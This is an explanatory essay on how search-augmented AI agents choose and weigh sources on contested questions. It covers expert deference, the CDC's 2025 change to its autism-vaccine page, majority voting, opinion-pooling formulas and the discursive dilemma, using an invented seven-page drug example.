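# Whom search-augmented AI agents should defer to on contested questions

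## How a search agent picks its sources, and the problem of disagreeing experts

A search-augmented agent is a language model that searches the web, reads the pages it finds and writes an answer with citations. ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek all do this for some of the questions people ask them. Many of those questions have undisputed answers, such as the year the Eiffel Tower opened. On a contested question, sources that some informed people trust give incompatible answers, and the agent still has to respond. It usually cannot repeat the trials or surveys behind those answers, so it defers to a source. This means it adopts the source's view, or moves towards it, because the source holds that view rather than because the agent has checked the reasons.

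An agent's source policy is the rule it uses to decide which sources to retrieve, believe and cite. A developer may write this policy down. If nobody has, the agent still has one in effect, made up of habits from training, a search engine's ranking and a few lines of instructions, and perhaps no single person chose the result.

### Where the agent defers, and to whom

The model first decides whether to search at all. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,000 prompts to models from four companies. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. A model that does not search relies on its training text, so it still defers to sources, though it mostly cannot name them. The companies' instructions partly determine when a model searches, and training determines the rest. OpenAI's instructions for GPT-5.3-chat,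 for example, require a search on medical, legal and financial questions where an error could do harm. When the researchers gave those instructions to another OpenAI model, o4-mini, it searched on 478 prompts, down from 634 but still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat.

The model then writes a query. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and, after seeing the results, for "CHS-114 conference 2025". Amani and colleagues traced where such terms come from in conversations that 613 users donated. Early queries draw on the user's latest message and the conversation before it, and later queries draw increasingly on the pages already found. So the agent defers a little to the user's framing and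 then to the first pages it finds, because they supply terms for the next search. A user who asks why a drug saves lives, for example, has already assumed that it does.

Next, the agent relies on a search engine's index and ranking. This is probably the largest act of deference in the process, because the agent can't weigh a page that the engine never returned. The engine's operator sets the rules and publishes little about them. OpenAI says its ranking depends on "multiple factors", and a site is eligible only if it admits OpenAI's crawler. Some queries go to outside search providers. OpenAI may send queries from Enterprise and Edu customers to Bing, in which case Microsoft's index and ranking apply. Searches return few results. In the donated conversations, Amani and colleagues counted an average of 14 results per query for ChatGPT, about nine for Claude and Grok, and about five for DeepSeek.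 Reddit and YouTube dominated the results for ChatGPT and Grok but were absent from Claude's.

A developer who builds on one of these models can partly overrule the ranking. OpenAI's developer guide describes a setting that allows up to 100 web domains or blocks up to 100. In the guide's sample search on how doctors use semaglutide for diabetes, the allowed sites are PubMed, ClinicalTrials.gov, the World Health Organization and two US health agencies, and the blocked sites are Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the corresponding guide for Claude, describes similar lists. Another sample in OpenAI's guide uses the prompt to tell the model to prioritise peer-reviewed research, health organisations, regulators and company earnings reports. Software enforces a domain list, while a prompt instruction leaves the model to work out which sources are reliable.

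The agent chooses which search results to open, and often it opens none. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested models on facts that had changed after their training ended. GPT-5.6 Luna, using its own search tool, answered from snippets (the short extracts that a search engine shows under each result) in 53.6% of episodes. In one episode, asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, the model ran one search, received 18 results, opened no page and answered yes, citing PayPal's own site. Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier. An agent that stops at the snippet defers to both the page and the search engine's choice of extract. Across seven model configurations given an identical list of results, answers from snippets alone were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. This is an association,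 since the difficulty of a question may also affect whether a model opens a page.

Developers can also write rules for this step, but the rules tend to leave the hard part unspecified. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) prints the instructions for one research agent. Under these instructions, the agent should inspect any "promising" candidate document and stop searching as soon as it has enough evidence. The instructions don't define what makes a document promising or how much evidence is enough. The second omission matters a great deal on contested questions, because an agent that stops after the first page that gives a confident answer may never learn that there was a dispute.

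A search agent may trust its own memory over the source it reads, even though nobody wrote a rule telling it to. Walters and colleagues gave a small model, qwen3-8b, claims about sport together with the Wikipedia page that contradicted the outdated ones. It still endorsed the outdated claim in 8 of 49 cases, down from 16 of 49 when it had to find the page itself. Larger models did much better on the same test. Errors by gemma-4-31b, for example, fell from 14 in 50 to none.

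Last, the agent writes its answer and cites only some of the sources behind it. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), an agent built on GPT-5.4 retrieved a median of 12 documents per question and cited six. Amani and colleagues checked individual claims in answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Depending on the system and setting, 14% to 53% of the claims were supported only by search results that the answer did not cite. Developers can request the full list of pages consulted from OpenAI's tool, but readers who rely on the citations see only some of them. This selection is one reason Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, calls these systems gatekeepers.

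### Three kinds of contested question

How an agent should answer depends on why its sources conflict. Sometimes experts disagree with each other, as when two competent research groups run trials of the same drug and get opposite results. Sometimes experts agree but much of the public disagrees with them; evolution is the standard example. And sometimes the dispute is about values. People can accept every figure in a trial report and still disagree about whether a health service should pay a very high price for two more months of life.

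*DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) sorts conflicts between retrieved pages by cause and assigns a desired behaviour to each. The agent should prefer the newer source when information is outdated, disregard the inaccurate source when there is misinformation, and set out the debate neutrally when opinions or research findings conflict. The last category includes both "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?" and "Is paracetamol more effective than placebo?", which do not seem to belong together. More trials could settle the question about paracetamol, and until then some of the existing trials deserve more weight than others. It is hard to say what the equivalent of a trial would be for the question about human nature.

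The scheme is still in use. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to place each set of search results in exactly one category. Its example of misinformation is a source that answers Tel Aviv when another gives the supposedly correct answer, Jerusalem, although governments disagree about Jerusalem's status. Someone must decide which source is right before classifying a conflict as misinformation, and who the experts are before saying that they agree.

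### The novice and the two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can justifiably trust one of two disagreeing experts over the other, which he called the novice/2-expert problem. The novice has no opinions in the field, or too little confidence in them to use them to judge the experts. A scientist judging a colleague, by contrast, can start from her own beliefs about the subject. The experts are putative, meaning that each claims to be an expert and the novice does not know whether either really is. Goldman defines a real expert as someone with a substantial number of true beliefs in the field and the skill to apply them to new questions, so a good reputation is not enough.

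Some philosophers of testimony, Tyler Burge and Richard Foley among them, hold that a person's bare assertion gives a hearer some reason to believe it, even if the hearer knows nothing about the speaker. Goldman leaves that principle standing but points out that it cannot help here. The two experts contradict each other, the hearer cannot believe both, and the principle supports each equally. What breaks the tie has to be something the novice learns about the speakers, or about what other people think. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence, and does not claim that the list is complete:

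- The experts' arguments: a novice who cannot check the technical premises may still notice that one expert has an answer to every objection and the other has none.
- Agreement by other experts: the novice can find out how many other people in the field side with each of the two.
- Credentials and appraisals: degrees, accreditations and ratings record what other experts have concluded about the competence of these two.
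- Interests and biases: Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions and only 5% of those with drug-company sponsors did.
- Track record: a novice who cannot predict an eclipse can still look up on the day and see whether the astronomer was right.

A search agent only partly fits the role of novice. Goldman assumes that limits of time, cost or ability keep the novice from becoming an expert before the decision is due. A model that has trained on much of the medical literature and can read forty more papers in a few minutes may not be a novice in his sense. One of the main differences between the policies below is how far they let the agent act on its own judgement. The agent also relays expert opinion to a human reader, who usually is a novice. Goldman closed by asking what "communicational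 intermediaries" might turn a novice's blind trust in experts into justified belief. A search agent could be such an intermediary, but its reader would then have to decide whether to trust it.

### What one source's answer is worth

Goldman measures the worth of an expert's opinion with a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a source is right 80% of the time about whether a drug lowers mortality, both when the drug does and when it doesn't. The probability of a yes from this source is 0.8 if the drug lowers mortality and 0.2 if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio of a yes is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4.

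The odds after hearing from the source are the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio. A starting probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1. A yes raises them to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. A no from the same source has a ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or one quarter, and lowers the probability from 50% to 20%. The result depends heavily on the starting probability. If the claim had looked only 10% likely at first, the same yes would have raised it to about 31%.

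By the same calculation, a confident, well-credentialed source can be worthless as evidence. If a company would report that its drug works whether or not it does, the report is equally probable either way, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. An agent can multiply the ratios from several sources only if the sources are conditionally independent, meaning that, given whether the claim is true, what one source reports doesn't change the probability of what another reports.

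### Seven pages about a drug

The following example, used throughout, is invented. A user asks a search agent whether a drug lowers mortality, and the agent finds seven pages.

| Page | Its answer | Where the text comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | An original source |
| B, C, D, E | Yes | Reprints of A |
| F | No | A health agency |
| G | No | A separate research group |

Each of the three original sources, A, F and G, is right 80% of the time. The starting probability that the drug lowers mortality is one half. Whether it does is a factual question on which experts disagree. If the user asked whether the drug was worth its side effects, the question would become partly one of values.

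The earlier steps of the search can bias the answer before the agent applies any policy for weighing the pages. A search engine that returns five results might return only pages A to E. An agent that reads only snippets might not detect that B to E carry the same text as A, particularly if each site has written its own headline. With an allow-list like the one in OpenAI's sample, the agent might retrieve only page F.

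Suppose, though, that all seven pages reach the agent and that it reads them. It could then follow any of six policies:

1. Defer to credentialed experts and official bodies, giving their word more weight than that of other sources.
2. Go with the majority of the sources, or average their opinions into a single probability.
3. Count only sources that are independent of one another, so that a copy adds nothing to its original.
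4. Trust the sources with the best track record on past questions whose answers have since become known.
5. Let the agent judge the arguments itself, and side with whichever case it finds stronger on the evidence.
6. Report the dispute, with who holds which view and why, and leave the verdict to the reader.

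## Defer to credentialed experts and official bodies

People who ask a search agent about a drug usually can't assess the trials or the researchers who ran them, but they can see whether an author is a professor of cardiology or whether a page belongs to a national health agency. Under the first policy, the agent relies on signs like these. The strictest version has the agent adopt the expert's or official body's answer outright.

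### What credentials and official status are evidence of

Goldman treats a degree or a professional licence as a form of agreement among experts. He assumes that examiners certify a trainee once she has mastered the methods they consider fundamental and accepts what they regard as the basic facts of the field. An agent can use the examiners' judgment of an oncologist without understanding oncology.

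A health agency can pay specialists to read hundreds of studies and debate them before it publishes guidance, which is far more scrutiny than an agent gives a question by opening five search results. Until November 2025, for example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its page on autism and vaccines only after consulting specialists at two of its own centres, according to CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines* (2025). Official status is also hard to fake, since only US government bodies can get a .gov address.

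US courts have long used a version of this policy. From 1923 to 1993, according to Goldman, the principle behind scientific testimony had to have "gained general acceptance" in its field. The Supreme Court replaced that test with four criteria, two of which, general acceptance and peer review, still depend on what other experts think. Google tells its search quality raters, who grade samples of its results, to hold health pages to a stricter standard than most and to mark down those that contradict well-established expert consensus. OpenAI's sample allow-list for medical searches is cruder, since it names websites. The two US agencies on it are the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). As later sections show, models also tend to favour government sources without any such list. Who may draw one up is disputed.

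A credential is limited evidence because it describes a person at the time she earned it, while the agent needs to judge a particular claim she made later. The philosopher Thomas Grundmann's *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* gives the example of Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS. Peer review is also weaker evidence than people often suppose, because reviewers accept papers that they find important and well argued, including some whose conclusions they reject.

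A more serious problem is that a credential is only as good as the field that awards it. If credentials record agreement among experts, then a diploma in astrology records agreement among astrologers. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes, who argued that the mental health professions had plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise. Goldman proposes starting with people whose success outsiders can verify, such as engineers whose repairs work, and extending trust to the people they train. On that account, a credential's value depends on someone's track record, so it is much less clear what credentials are worth in fields where nobody can check track records.

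### Interests and other warning signs

A well-qualified source may also have a reason to mislead. In Goldman's figures on cancer drugs, 38% of economic analyses sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by companies. The figures don't cover clinical trials, but they give a rough idea of how much a sponsor can matter.

If the nonprofit studies were all correct and both groups studied equally good drugs, 38 of every 100 drugs in the company-funded studies deserved an unfavourable conclusion, but at most 5 got one. A company-funded report that isn't unfavourable is then almost as probable for a bad drug (33 in 38, or 87%) as for a good one (at most 100%). The likelihood ratio is about 1.15, which would raise a 50% probability that a drug is good to only 54%. The true ratio could be higher, because these assumptions favour the nonprofit studies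 and companies may mostly sponsor analyses of drugs they expect to do well. An unfavourable company-funded report would be much stronger evidence, since the sponsor had a strong incentive to avoid it.

In 2011 the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposed criteria that laypeople could use to assess scientific testimony. They cover the speaker's expertise, honesty and responsibility in handling evidence, and whether the experts agree. Grundmann takes from her several warning signs to check for besides money: past fraud, misrepresenting opponents, picking out favourable evidence and avoiding peer review. A search agent can look for these fairly well, because retractions, funding statements and published replies are often easy to find online. Grundmann adds that finding none of them proves little, since many honest and impartial people lack expertise in the subject.

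### Whether an authority's answer should replace the agent's own reasons

Suppose the agent finds a source with good credentials and no warning signs, but the agent's own reading of the evidence supports the opposite conclusion. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's belief should replace one's own reasons, a view that Jennifer Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* describes and rejects. Zagzebski takes the idea from Joseph Raz's account of political authority. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light without weighing the law against her hurry. She still has reasons to drive on, but they no longer count. Similarly, on Zagzebski's view, someone who conscientiously judges that an authority is more likely than she is to reach the truth should adopt its belief without weighing her own evidence against it.

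Raz's argument for deference is based on error rates. Suppose a health agency is right on 80% of questions, the agent's own reading is right on 60%, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 48% of questions, only the agency on 32%, and only the agent on 12%. An agent that always follows the agency is right 80% of the time, but one that follows its own view in a random half of the disagreements is right only 70% of the time (48 + 16 + 6). Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and the subject has to predict the colour. Rats always choose green and score 75%. People tend to guess green on about three quarters of the trials and score roughly 62.5%.

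Lackey replies that the argument supports following the authority but doesn't show that the follower must set her own reasons aside. The numbers above support her reply. The agency's answer has a likelihood ratio of 4 and the agent's own reading has a ratio of 1.5, so an agent that weighs both will side with the agency in every disagreement and also score 80%. It can score higher if it makes an exception when it has overwhelming evidence that the agency is wrong.

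Lackey also challenges Zagzebski on absurd instructions. Zagzebski says that if a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, the patient trusts the doctor less than her own belief that this is too many, so the doctor stops being an authority for her. Lackey thinks the patient is still weighing the doctor's view against her own. And if followers keep trusting an authority, as members of cults and racist movements do, the replacement view makes it rational for them to accept whatever he teaches.

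For a search agent, the most important objection to letting an authority's answer replace all other considerations is that this gives no guidance when two authorities disagree, since each answer is supposed to replace the other.

Grundmann defends the replacement view, arguing that once a layperson recognises that an expert has considered more of the evidence and reasons better about it, she has grounds to think that using her own reasons would only lead her astray. This seems right when the expert has seen all the evidence she has, but it fails when an AI agent finds a large trial that came out after the agency last revised its page, because the agency can't have considered that trial.

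Lackey's alternative is to treat the expert as an adviser and weigh the expert's testimony with the other evidence. Jurors do this when each side calls its own expert. She says a complete novice can do it too, because evidence that a forensic scientist is reliable may be nearly all the novice has, and it will then settle the question. An adviser must also be able to answer questions. In one of Lackey's examples, an oncologist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer purely on a colleague's word, without having seen the scans. The diagnosis is correct, but she could not explain it if he asked. An agent that relays a health agency's verdict from a search snippet would have much the same trouble explaining it.

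The adviser model is better as an account of how to use expert testimony than as a way to choose experts. Lackey suggests that a novice who can't tell which of two experts is more reliable can still tell which one explains the issues more clearly or listens better. Goldman similarly proposes that skill in debate indicates expertise, but Grundmann doubts this because a quack may debate as well as a real expert. Clear prose on a web page is even weaker evidence, because a language model can now write it for any position.

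### The CDC's page on autism and vaccines

On 19 November 2025 the CDC changed its page *Autism and Vaccines*, which had stated that "there is no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder". The CDC now says that the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "is not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies have not ruled out that infant vaccines cause it. It also accuses health authorities of ignoring studies that support a link.

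The CDC kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", with an asterisk. The footnote at first said the heading remained because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee, Bill Cassidy, a physician who had backed Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s confirmation as health secretary. It now says that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026) reported that the disputed claim was still there after an update in July 2026.

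CDC officials told CBS News that political appointees at the health department had devised the change without the agency's specialists. Kennedy later said he had ordered it himself. The department's spokesman, Andrew Nixon, called it a "common-sense update" and said studies had not definitively ruled out a link.

It's true that a link has not been ruled out, but this tells a reader very little, because the same could be said of a link with one chance in a million. Studies can't prove that one thing never causes another, but each large study that looks for a link and finds none lowers the odds that one exists. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, pointed to more than 40 high-quality studies by independent researchers in seven countries, covering over 5.6 million people. The page relies heavily on older reviews that found too little evidence either way on particular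 infant vaccines, such as the one against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. For the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, it states that the reviews found no association, with a high strength of evidence, but then disputes the underlying studies.

Scientific bodies objected at once. AcademyHealth, an association for health research, said the wording misrepresented a global scientific consensus. Debra Houry, who had resigned as the CDC's chief medical officer that August, said in CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change* (2025) that she would not trust the agency's information on autism. But a researcher who spoke to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, considered most of the CDC's other material on autism accurate and helpful. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported that Kennedy's own research programme had produced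 no evidence of a link by August 2026.

In *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (*Science*, 2026), the psychologist Robert Böhm and his colleagues tested how the two wordings affect readers. They divided 2,989 US adults into three groups, which read the old text, the new text or neither. As CIDRAP News' *Words matter* (2026) reports, people who read the new text judged vaccines riskier and were less inclined to get recommended vaccinations. They also trusted the CDC less and engaged in more conspiracy-based reasoning. The effect was similar whatever their politics. The old text tended to reduce uncertainty and increase willingness to vaccinate, according to the passages that Nautilus quotes.

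On average, the new text made readers more wary of vaccines even as it lowered their trust in the CDC, which published it. The study measured intentions, and its participants read the CDC's words directly. An AI assistant that repeated those words under the CDC's name would probably have some of the same effect, though its framing could strengthen or weaken that effect.

The case is hard for the policy because the page lost the specialists' review, which was the reason to defer to it, but kept every outward sign of authority. The address, the logo and the agency's name were the same on 20 November as a week earlier. Grundmann describes a man called Max who knows no advanced mathematics but passes on answers from a friend who is a world-class mathematician. Max is reliable only as long as his friend keeps answering, and a government website depends on its scientists in the same way.

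A rule to prefer the newer of two conflicting sources works well for finding a chief executive's name, but here it would make things worse by selecting the CDC's new text over the old one. A rule to defer to the CDC would have produced conflicting answers, because other CDC and FDA pages still stated that studies showed no link between vaccines and autism, as Disability Scoop's *CDC Revises Autism-Vaccine Stance, Alarming Experts* (2025) noted.

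### Deferring to the profession instead of one agency

A defender of the policy can reply that the people who deserve deference are the field's qualified researchers and doctors, across countries and institutions, and that an agency's page is normally a convenient summary of what they think. This version easily gets the right answer on autism and vaccines. The World Health Organization looked at research published through 2025 and concluded that the most rigorous studies do not support a causal link, and US paediatricians agree. A health secretary can have one page rewritten in a day but has no such power over researchers in six other countries. The reply would also have helped with Grundmann's example of Lysenkoism, the false theory of heredity that the Soviet state imposed on its biologists, because geneticists abroad rejected it.

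I think the reply succeeds, but it makes the policy harder to apply. Much of the policy's appeal was that an outsider, or a few lines of software, could recognise an official body from its web address, and "the profession" can't be identified so easily. Grundmann admits that the advice to follow expert agreement is circular for anyone who doesn't yet know who the experts are. He proposes presuming that working scientists are at least minimally expert until we learn that politics or fraud has corrupted the way their field works. An agent could treat official pages similarly, trusting them by default and checking for signs of trouble. In the CDC's case, several signs appeared within days, including the contradictory pages and the protests from professional bodies, but an agent that stops after the first authoritative result will miss them.

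Both sides make accusations, so the agent also has to check them instead of counting them. The new CDC text accuses health authorities of ignoring inconvenient studies, which would be one of Anderson's warning signs. But the same page describes how reviewers at the Institute of Medicine read a study linking one vaccine to autism and explained that they discounted it because it used data from a passive reporting system and had no unvaccinated comparison group. The other side's accusation, that the change bypassed the agency's scientists, fits Kennedy's statement that he ordered it.

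Another weakness of counting institutions is that ten medical associations may all rely on the same few studies. Goldman considers a bias that runs through a whole field harder for novices to detect than a financial interest, and a comparison across countries would not expose such a bias if researchers everywhere shared it.

For some questions, the single agency is still the right source. If a user asks which vaccines the CDC currently recommends for infants, the CDC's answer settles the question, even if its reasons are poor, because the agency is reporting its own decision. Raz's red light is a similar case, since drivers must stop because the law says so. Whether a vaccine causes autism is different, because no agency's decision can make it true.

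### The seven pages under this policy

In the drug example, the agent follows page F, from the health agency, and answers that the drug does not lower mortality. If F's answer replaces everything else, the agent's confidence equals F's reliability, 80%. The four reprints of A make no difference, which is an advantage, although the agent ignores them because they lack official status and never has to recognize them as copies.

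The answer is less secure than it looks. If a leading cardiologist had written A, the policy would favour both A and F and need another rule to choose between them. If political appointees had written F and would have answered no whatever the trials showed, F's likelihood ratio would be 1, but an agent that judged F by its web address would still repeat F's answer with 80% confidence.

Suppose instead that G had sided with A. Two independent sources, each right 80% of the time, would then support yes, with a combined likelihood ratio of 4 × 4 = 16. F's no would outweigh them only if the agency were right more than 16 times in 17, or about 94% of the time. Some agencies may be that reliable on some questions, but a .gov address isn't enough to show that they are.

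## Go with the majority, or average the opinions

As the last version of the drug example showed, two independent sources that agree can outweigh a single agency more reliable than either of them. The second policy relies on this. In the simplest form, the agent counts the sources on each side and adopts the majority's answer. In a more refined form, it treats each source's view as a probability and combines them into a single probability.

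### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, proved the best-known result in favour of majorities in 1785. His jury theorem is about a group that settles a yes-or-no question by majority vote. It assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right and that this probability is above one half. The voters must also be independent, so that one voter's being right doesn't change the probability that another is. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 100%.

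If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time. The votes behave like tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Tails may well be ahead after 11 tosses, but it rarely is after 101.

By the same arithmetic, a majority is less reliable than a single member when the members are usually wrong. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority among 11 is right about 25% of the time, and among 101 about 2%. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out, people who are right about most things can still be wrong more often than not on particular kinds of question, such as trials in which the witnesses seem honest but are lying. On a health topic where most web pages repeat a popular misconception, a search agent would do better to pick a page at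 random than to follow the majority.

The encyclopedia rejects the conclusion that huge groups are infallible, partly because real voters share evidence and other influences, which the next section covers. It describes the claim that larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones as much more plausible. The theorem also applies only to questions with a right answer, so it can't help a health service decide whether two more months of life are worth the price.

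### Lewis's case for following expert consensus

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) goes much further than Condorcet. Lewis argues that your confidence in almost any claim should depend mainly on the credences (degrees of belief) of your "epistemic peers and superiors", meaning people who are as likely as you, or more likely, to get the question right. He thinks your own opinion should count for no more than one peer's, and that you should aim to believe whatever an "idealized expert consensus" would imply, however persuasive you find the arguments against it.

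His main argument is about symmetry. Adam and Beatrice are peers who have discussed at length whether a tree is an oak. Adam still puts the probability at 0.8 and Beatrice at 0.4. An outsider who knew only this would have no reason to favour either, and over many such disagreements he would make smaller errors by averaging the two estimates, which here gives 0.6. Adam and Beatrice know everything the outsider knows, so they should also settle on 0.6. Adam has seen the leaves and finds them convincing, but his 0.8 already reflects them, so adjusting the average towards his own view would count them twice.

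Averaging also cancels out errors. If people's guesses scatter around the true value, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of guesses, so ten people's average has about a third of one person's error. Lewis gives more weight to the views of people who know far more than others. He compares an amateur's opinion to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock, because someone who has read the clock learns almost nothing from the sundial.

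His advice is to find the people best placed to answer a question, believe their answer if they converge on one, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't. He mentions a poll of 38 US economists who were about evenly divided on whether a minimum wage reduces employment among low-skilled workers. Someone who has just learned the textbook argument that it must do so should assume that the economists know the argument too. A search agent could apply this rule fairly easily when a survey of experts exists. For example, about 97% of climate scientists accept that human activities are partly responsible for recent warming. Dellsén, in *Consensus versus Unanimity*, calls this agreement a clear reason for non-experts to believe it.

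The rule is harder to follow when the agent finds evidence that the experts haven't considered, such as a large trial published last week. Lewis says to forecast what the experts would think once they had seen it, and warns that most people who think their evidence overturns a consensus are mistaken. This is better than ignoring the trial, but until specialists respond in print, the agent has to base its forecast on its own reading of the trial, which the policy was supposed to make unnecessary.

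Critics also say the view is self-defeating, because most epistemologists reject it and a modest person should defer to them. Lewis admits he has no full solution and exempts modesty itself from the rule. He also suggests that his opponents may be defending a person's right to hold firm, without claiming that holding firm is more accurate. A developer choosing a source policy mostly cares about accuracy, so the objection matters less here than in philosophy.

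### Three formulas for combining probabilities

Splitting the difference is an opinion pool, a formula that combines several probabilities for a claim into one. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, compare three kinds. In the table, p₁ to pₙ are the sources' probabilities for a yes-or-no claim, and o₁ to oₙ are the same probabilities written as odds, so 0.8 becomes 4. The weights w₁ to wₙ sum to 1, and o₀ is the odds before anyone looked at the evidence. The last two columns use equal weights and o₀ = 1.

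| Pool | Formula | Suits sources that | Two sources at 0.8 | The seven pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | p = w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ | Need fair representation | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Geometric | odds = o₁^w₁ × … × oₙ^wₙ | Interpret the same evidence | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Multiplicative | odds = (o₁ × … × oₙ) ÷ o₀^(n−1) | Each have separate evidence | 0.94 | 0.98 |

A linear pool is a weighted average of the sources' probabilities. For a set of related claims, it is the only kind of pool that meets two conditions: the combined probability of each claim depends only on the sources' probabilities for that claim, and a view that all the sources share becomes the combined view. Dietrich and List think linear pooling can fairly represent a group's opinions but is hard to defend as a way to find the truth.

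When an agent averages probabilities, its answer can depend on whether the pages it found had already been updated with new evidence. Suppose two sources have studied the same evidence on a drug and put the probability that it works at 0.8 and 0.2. Then a new trial reports a result that is four times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't. An agent that averages first gets 0.5, then raises this to 0.8 after taking account of the trial. If the sources take account of the trial first, they move to 0.94 and 0.5, which average only 0.72. A geometric pool gives 0.8 in either order.

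Geometric pools make sense when the sources have the same evidence and differ only in how they interpret it. If two sources have read the same trials and both arrive at 0.8, their agreement adds no evidence, so 0.8 is a reasonable combined figure. But if each has run its own trial, the agent has two pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. The combined odds are 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94, which is what the multiplicative pool gives.

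This also limits Lewis's argument. Lewis says that Adam and Beatrice should still average their credences if they can't talk and know only each other's credences. Suppose they both started at 0.5, then Adam examined only the leaves and Beatrice only the bark. If the two clues are independent, the combined odds are 4 × ⅔, or 8 to 3, and the right probability is 0.73, not the average, 0.6.

Dividing by o₀ in the multiplicative formula prevents the agent from counting the starting probability more than once. Suppose a claim looked 10% likely at first, and two independent sources each raised it to 31%. Together they should raise it to 64%. Without the division, the formula would give 16%, which is lower than either source's figure.

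Most real cases fall between these extremes. A health agency and a research group may both rely on the same six trials, while the group has also run a seventh. Dietrich and List say that partly shared evidence needs a more complicated formula than either the geometric or the multiplicative pool. To choose a pool, an agent would have to find out which studies each source used, which it can often do from the references but not from a search snippet. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, likewise judge pools partly by the purposes they serve.

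Geometric pools have another practical drawback. If six sources give a claim a probability of 0.8 and one gives it zero, the linear pool gives 0.69 but the geometric pool gives zero. An agent using a geometric pool would let one page overrule all the others if it read a flat denial as a probability of zero.

In the table, each yes among the seven pages counts as 0.8 and each no as 0.2. A simple count gives yes by five to two, and all three pools also favour yes, whereas deferring to the health agency gave no. The multiplicative pool gives the most confident yes because it mistakenly counts the four reprints of page A as four more pieces of evidence (discussed in the next section). An agent may lean towards yes even without a written rule, since language models tend to favour statements they see repeated (discussed in a later section).

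Unequal weights can reverse the answer. If the health agency gets half the total weight and the other six pages share the rest equally, the linear pool falls to 0.45. The agent then needs a way to set the weights.

### Letting the sources weigh one another

Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner, in their 1981 book *Rational Consensus in Science and Society*, proposed that the members of a group should set the weights themselves. Each member i divides a total weight of 1 among all the members, including herself, and wᵢⱼ is the weight she gives to member j. She then replaces her probability with a weighted average of everyone's:

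pᵢ(next round) = wᵢ₁p₁ + wᵢ₂p₂ + … + wᵢₙpₙ

The members repeat this with the same weights and their new probabilities. If everyone gives everyone else some weight, the probabilities converge on a single value.

Suppose a researcher gives a claim a probability of 0.8 and an agency gives it 0.2. In each round, both replace their probability with a weighted average of the two. The researcher gives herself a weight of 0.7 and the agency 0.3, while the agency gives itself 0.9 and her 0.1. After one round they are at 0.62 and 0.26, after two rounds at 0.51 and 0.30, and eventually both converge to 0.35. A single linear pool would give the same result if the agency had three quarters of the weight, because the researcher gives the agency three times the weight it gives her.

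Web pages don't publish weights for one another, so an agent would have to infer them from something like citations or links. Google's original ranking method, PageRank, used similar mathematics to calculate a page's importance from the links to it. But a link may express criticism, and a famous page can attract links without being accurate. Goldman also objects that the model would give a guru's uncritical followers weight of their own, although they add nothing to the guru's opinion.

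### How majority voting can produce a contradiction

A search agent rarely answers with a single yes or no. It writes a report containing many claims, and it might check each one against its sources and keep those that most of them support. Suppose three sources have studied whether a different drug lowers mortality in men and in women:

| | Works in men | Works in women | Works in both |
|---|---|---|---|
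| Source 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Source 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers contradict each other, even though each source is consistent. A report based on those answers would state that the drug works in men and that it works in women, but that it doesn't work in both.

Legal scholars first studied this problem in courts with several judges. A majority may find that a contract was valid, and a majority may find that the defendant's conduct would breach it, yet only a minority finds the defendant liable. Philosophers call the general problem the discursive dilemma. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) give an example in which three employees consider giving up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. A majority accepts each of three claims: the danger is serious, the device would work, and the loss is bearable.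 But each employee rejects a different claim, so all of them vote against the plan.

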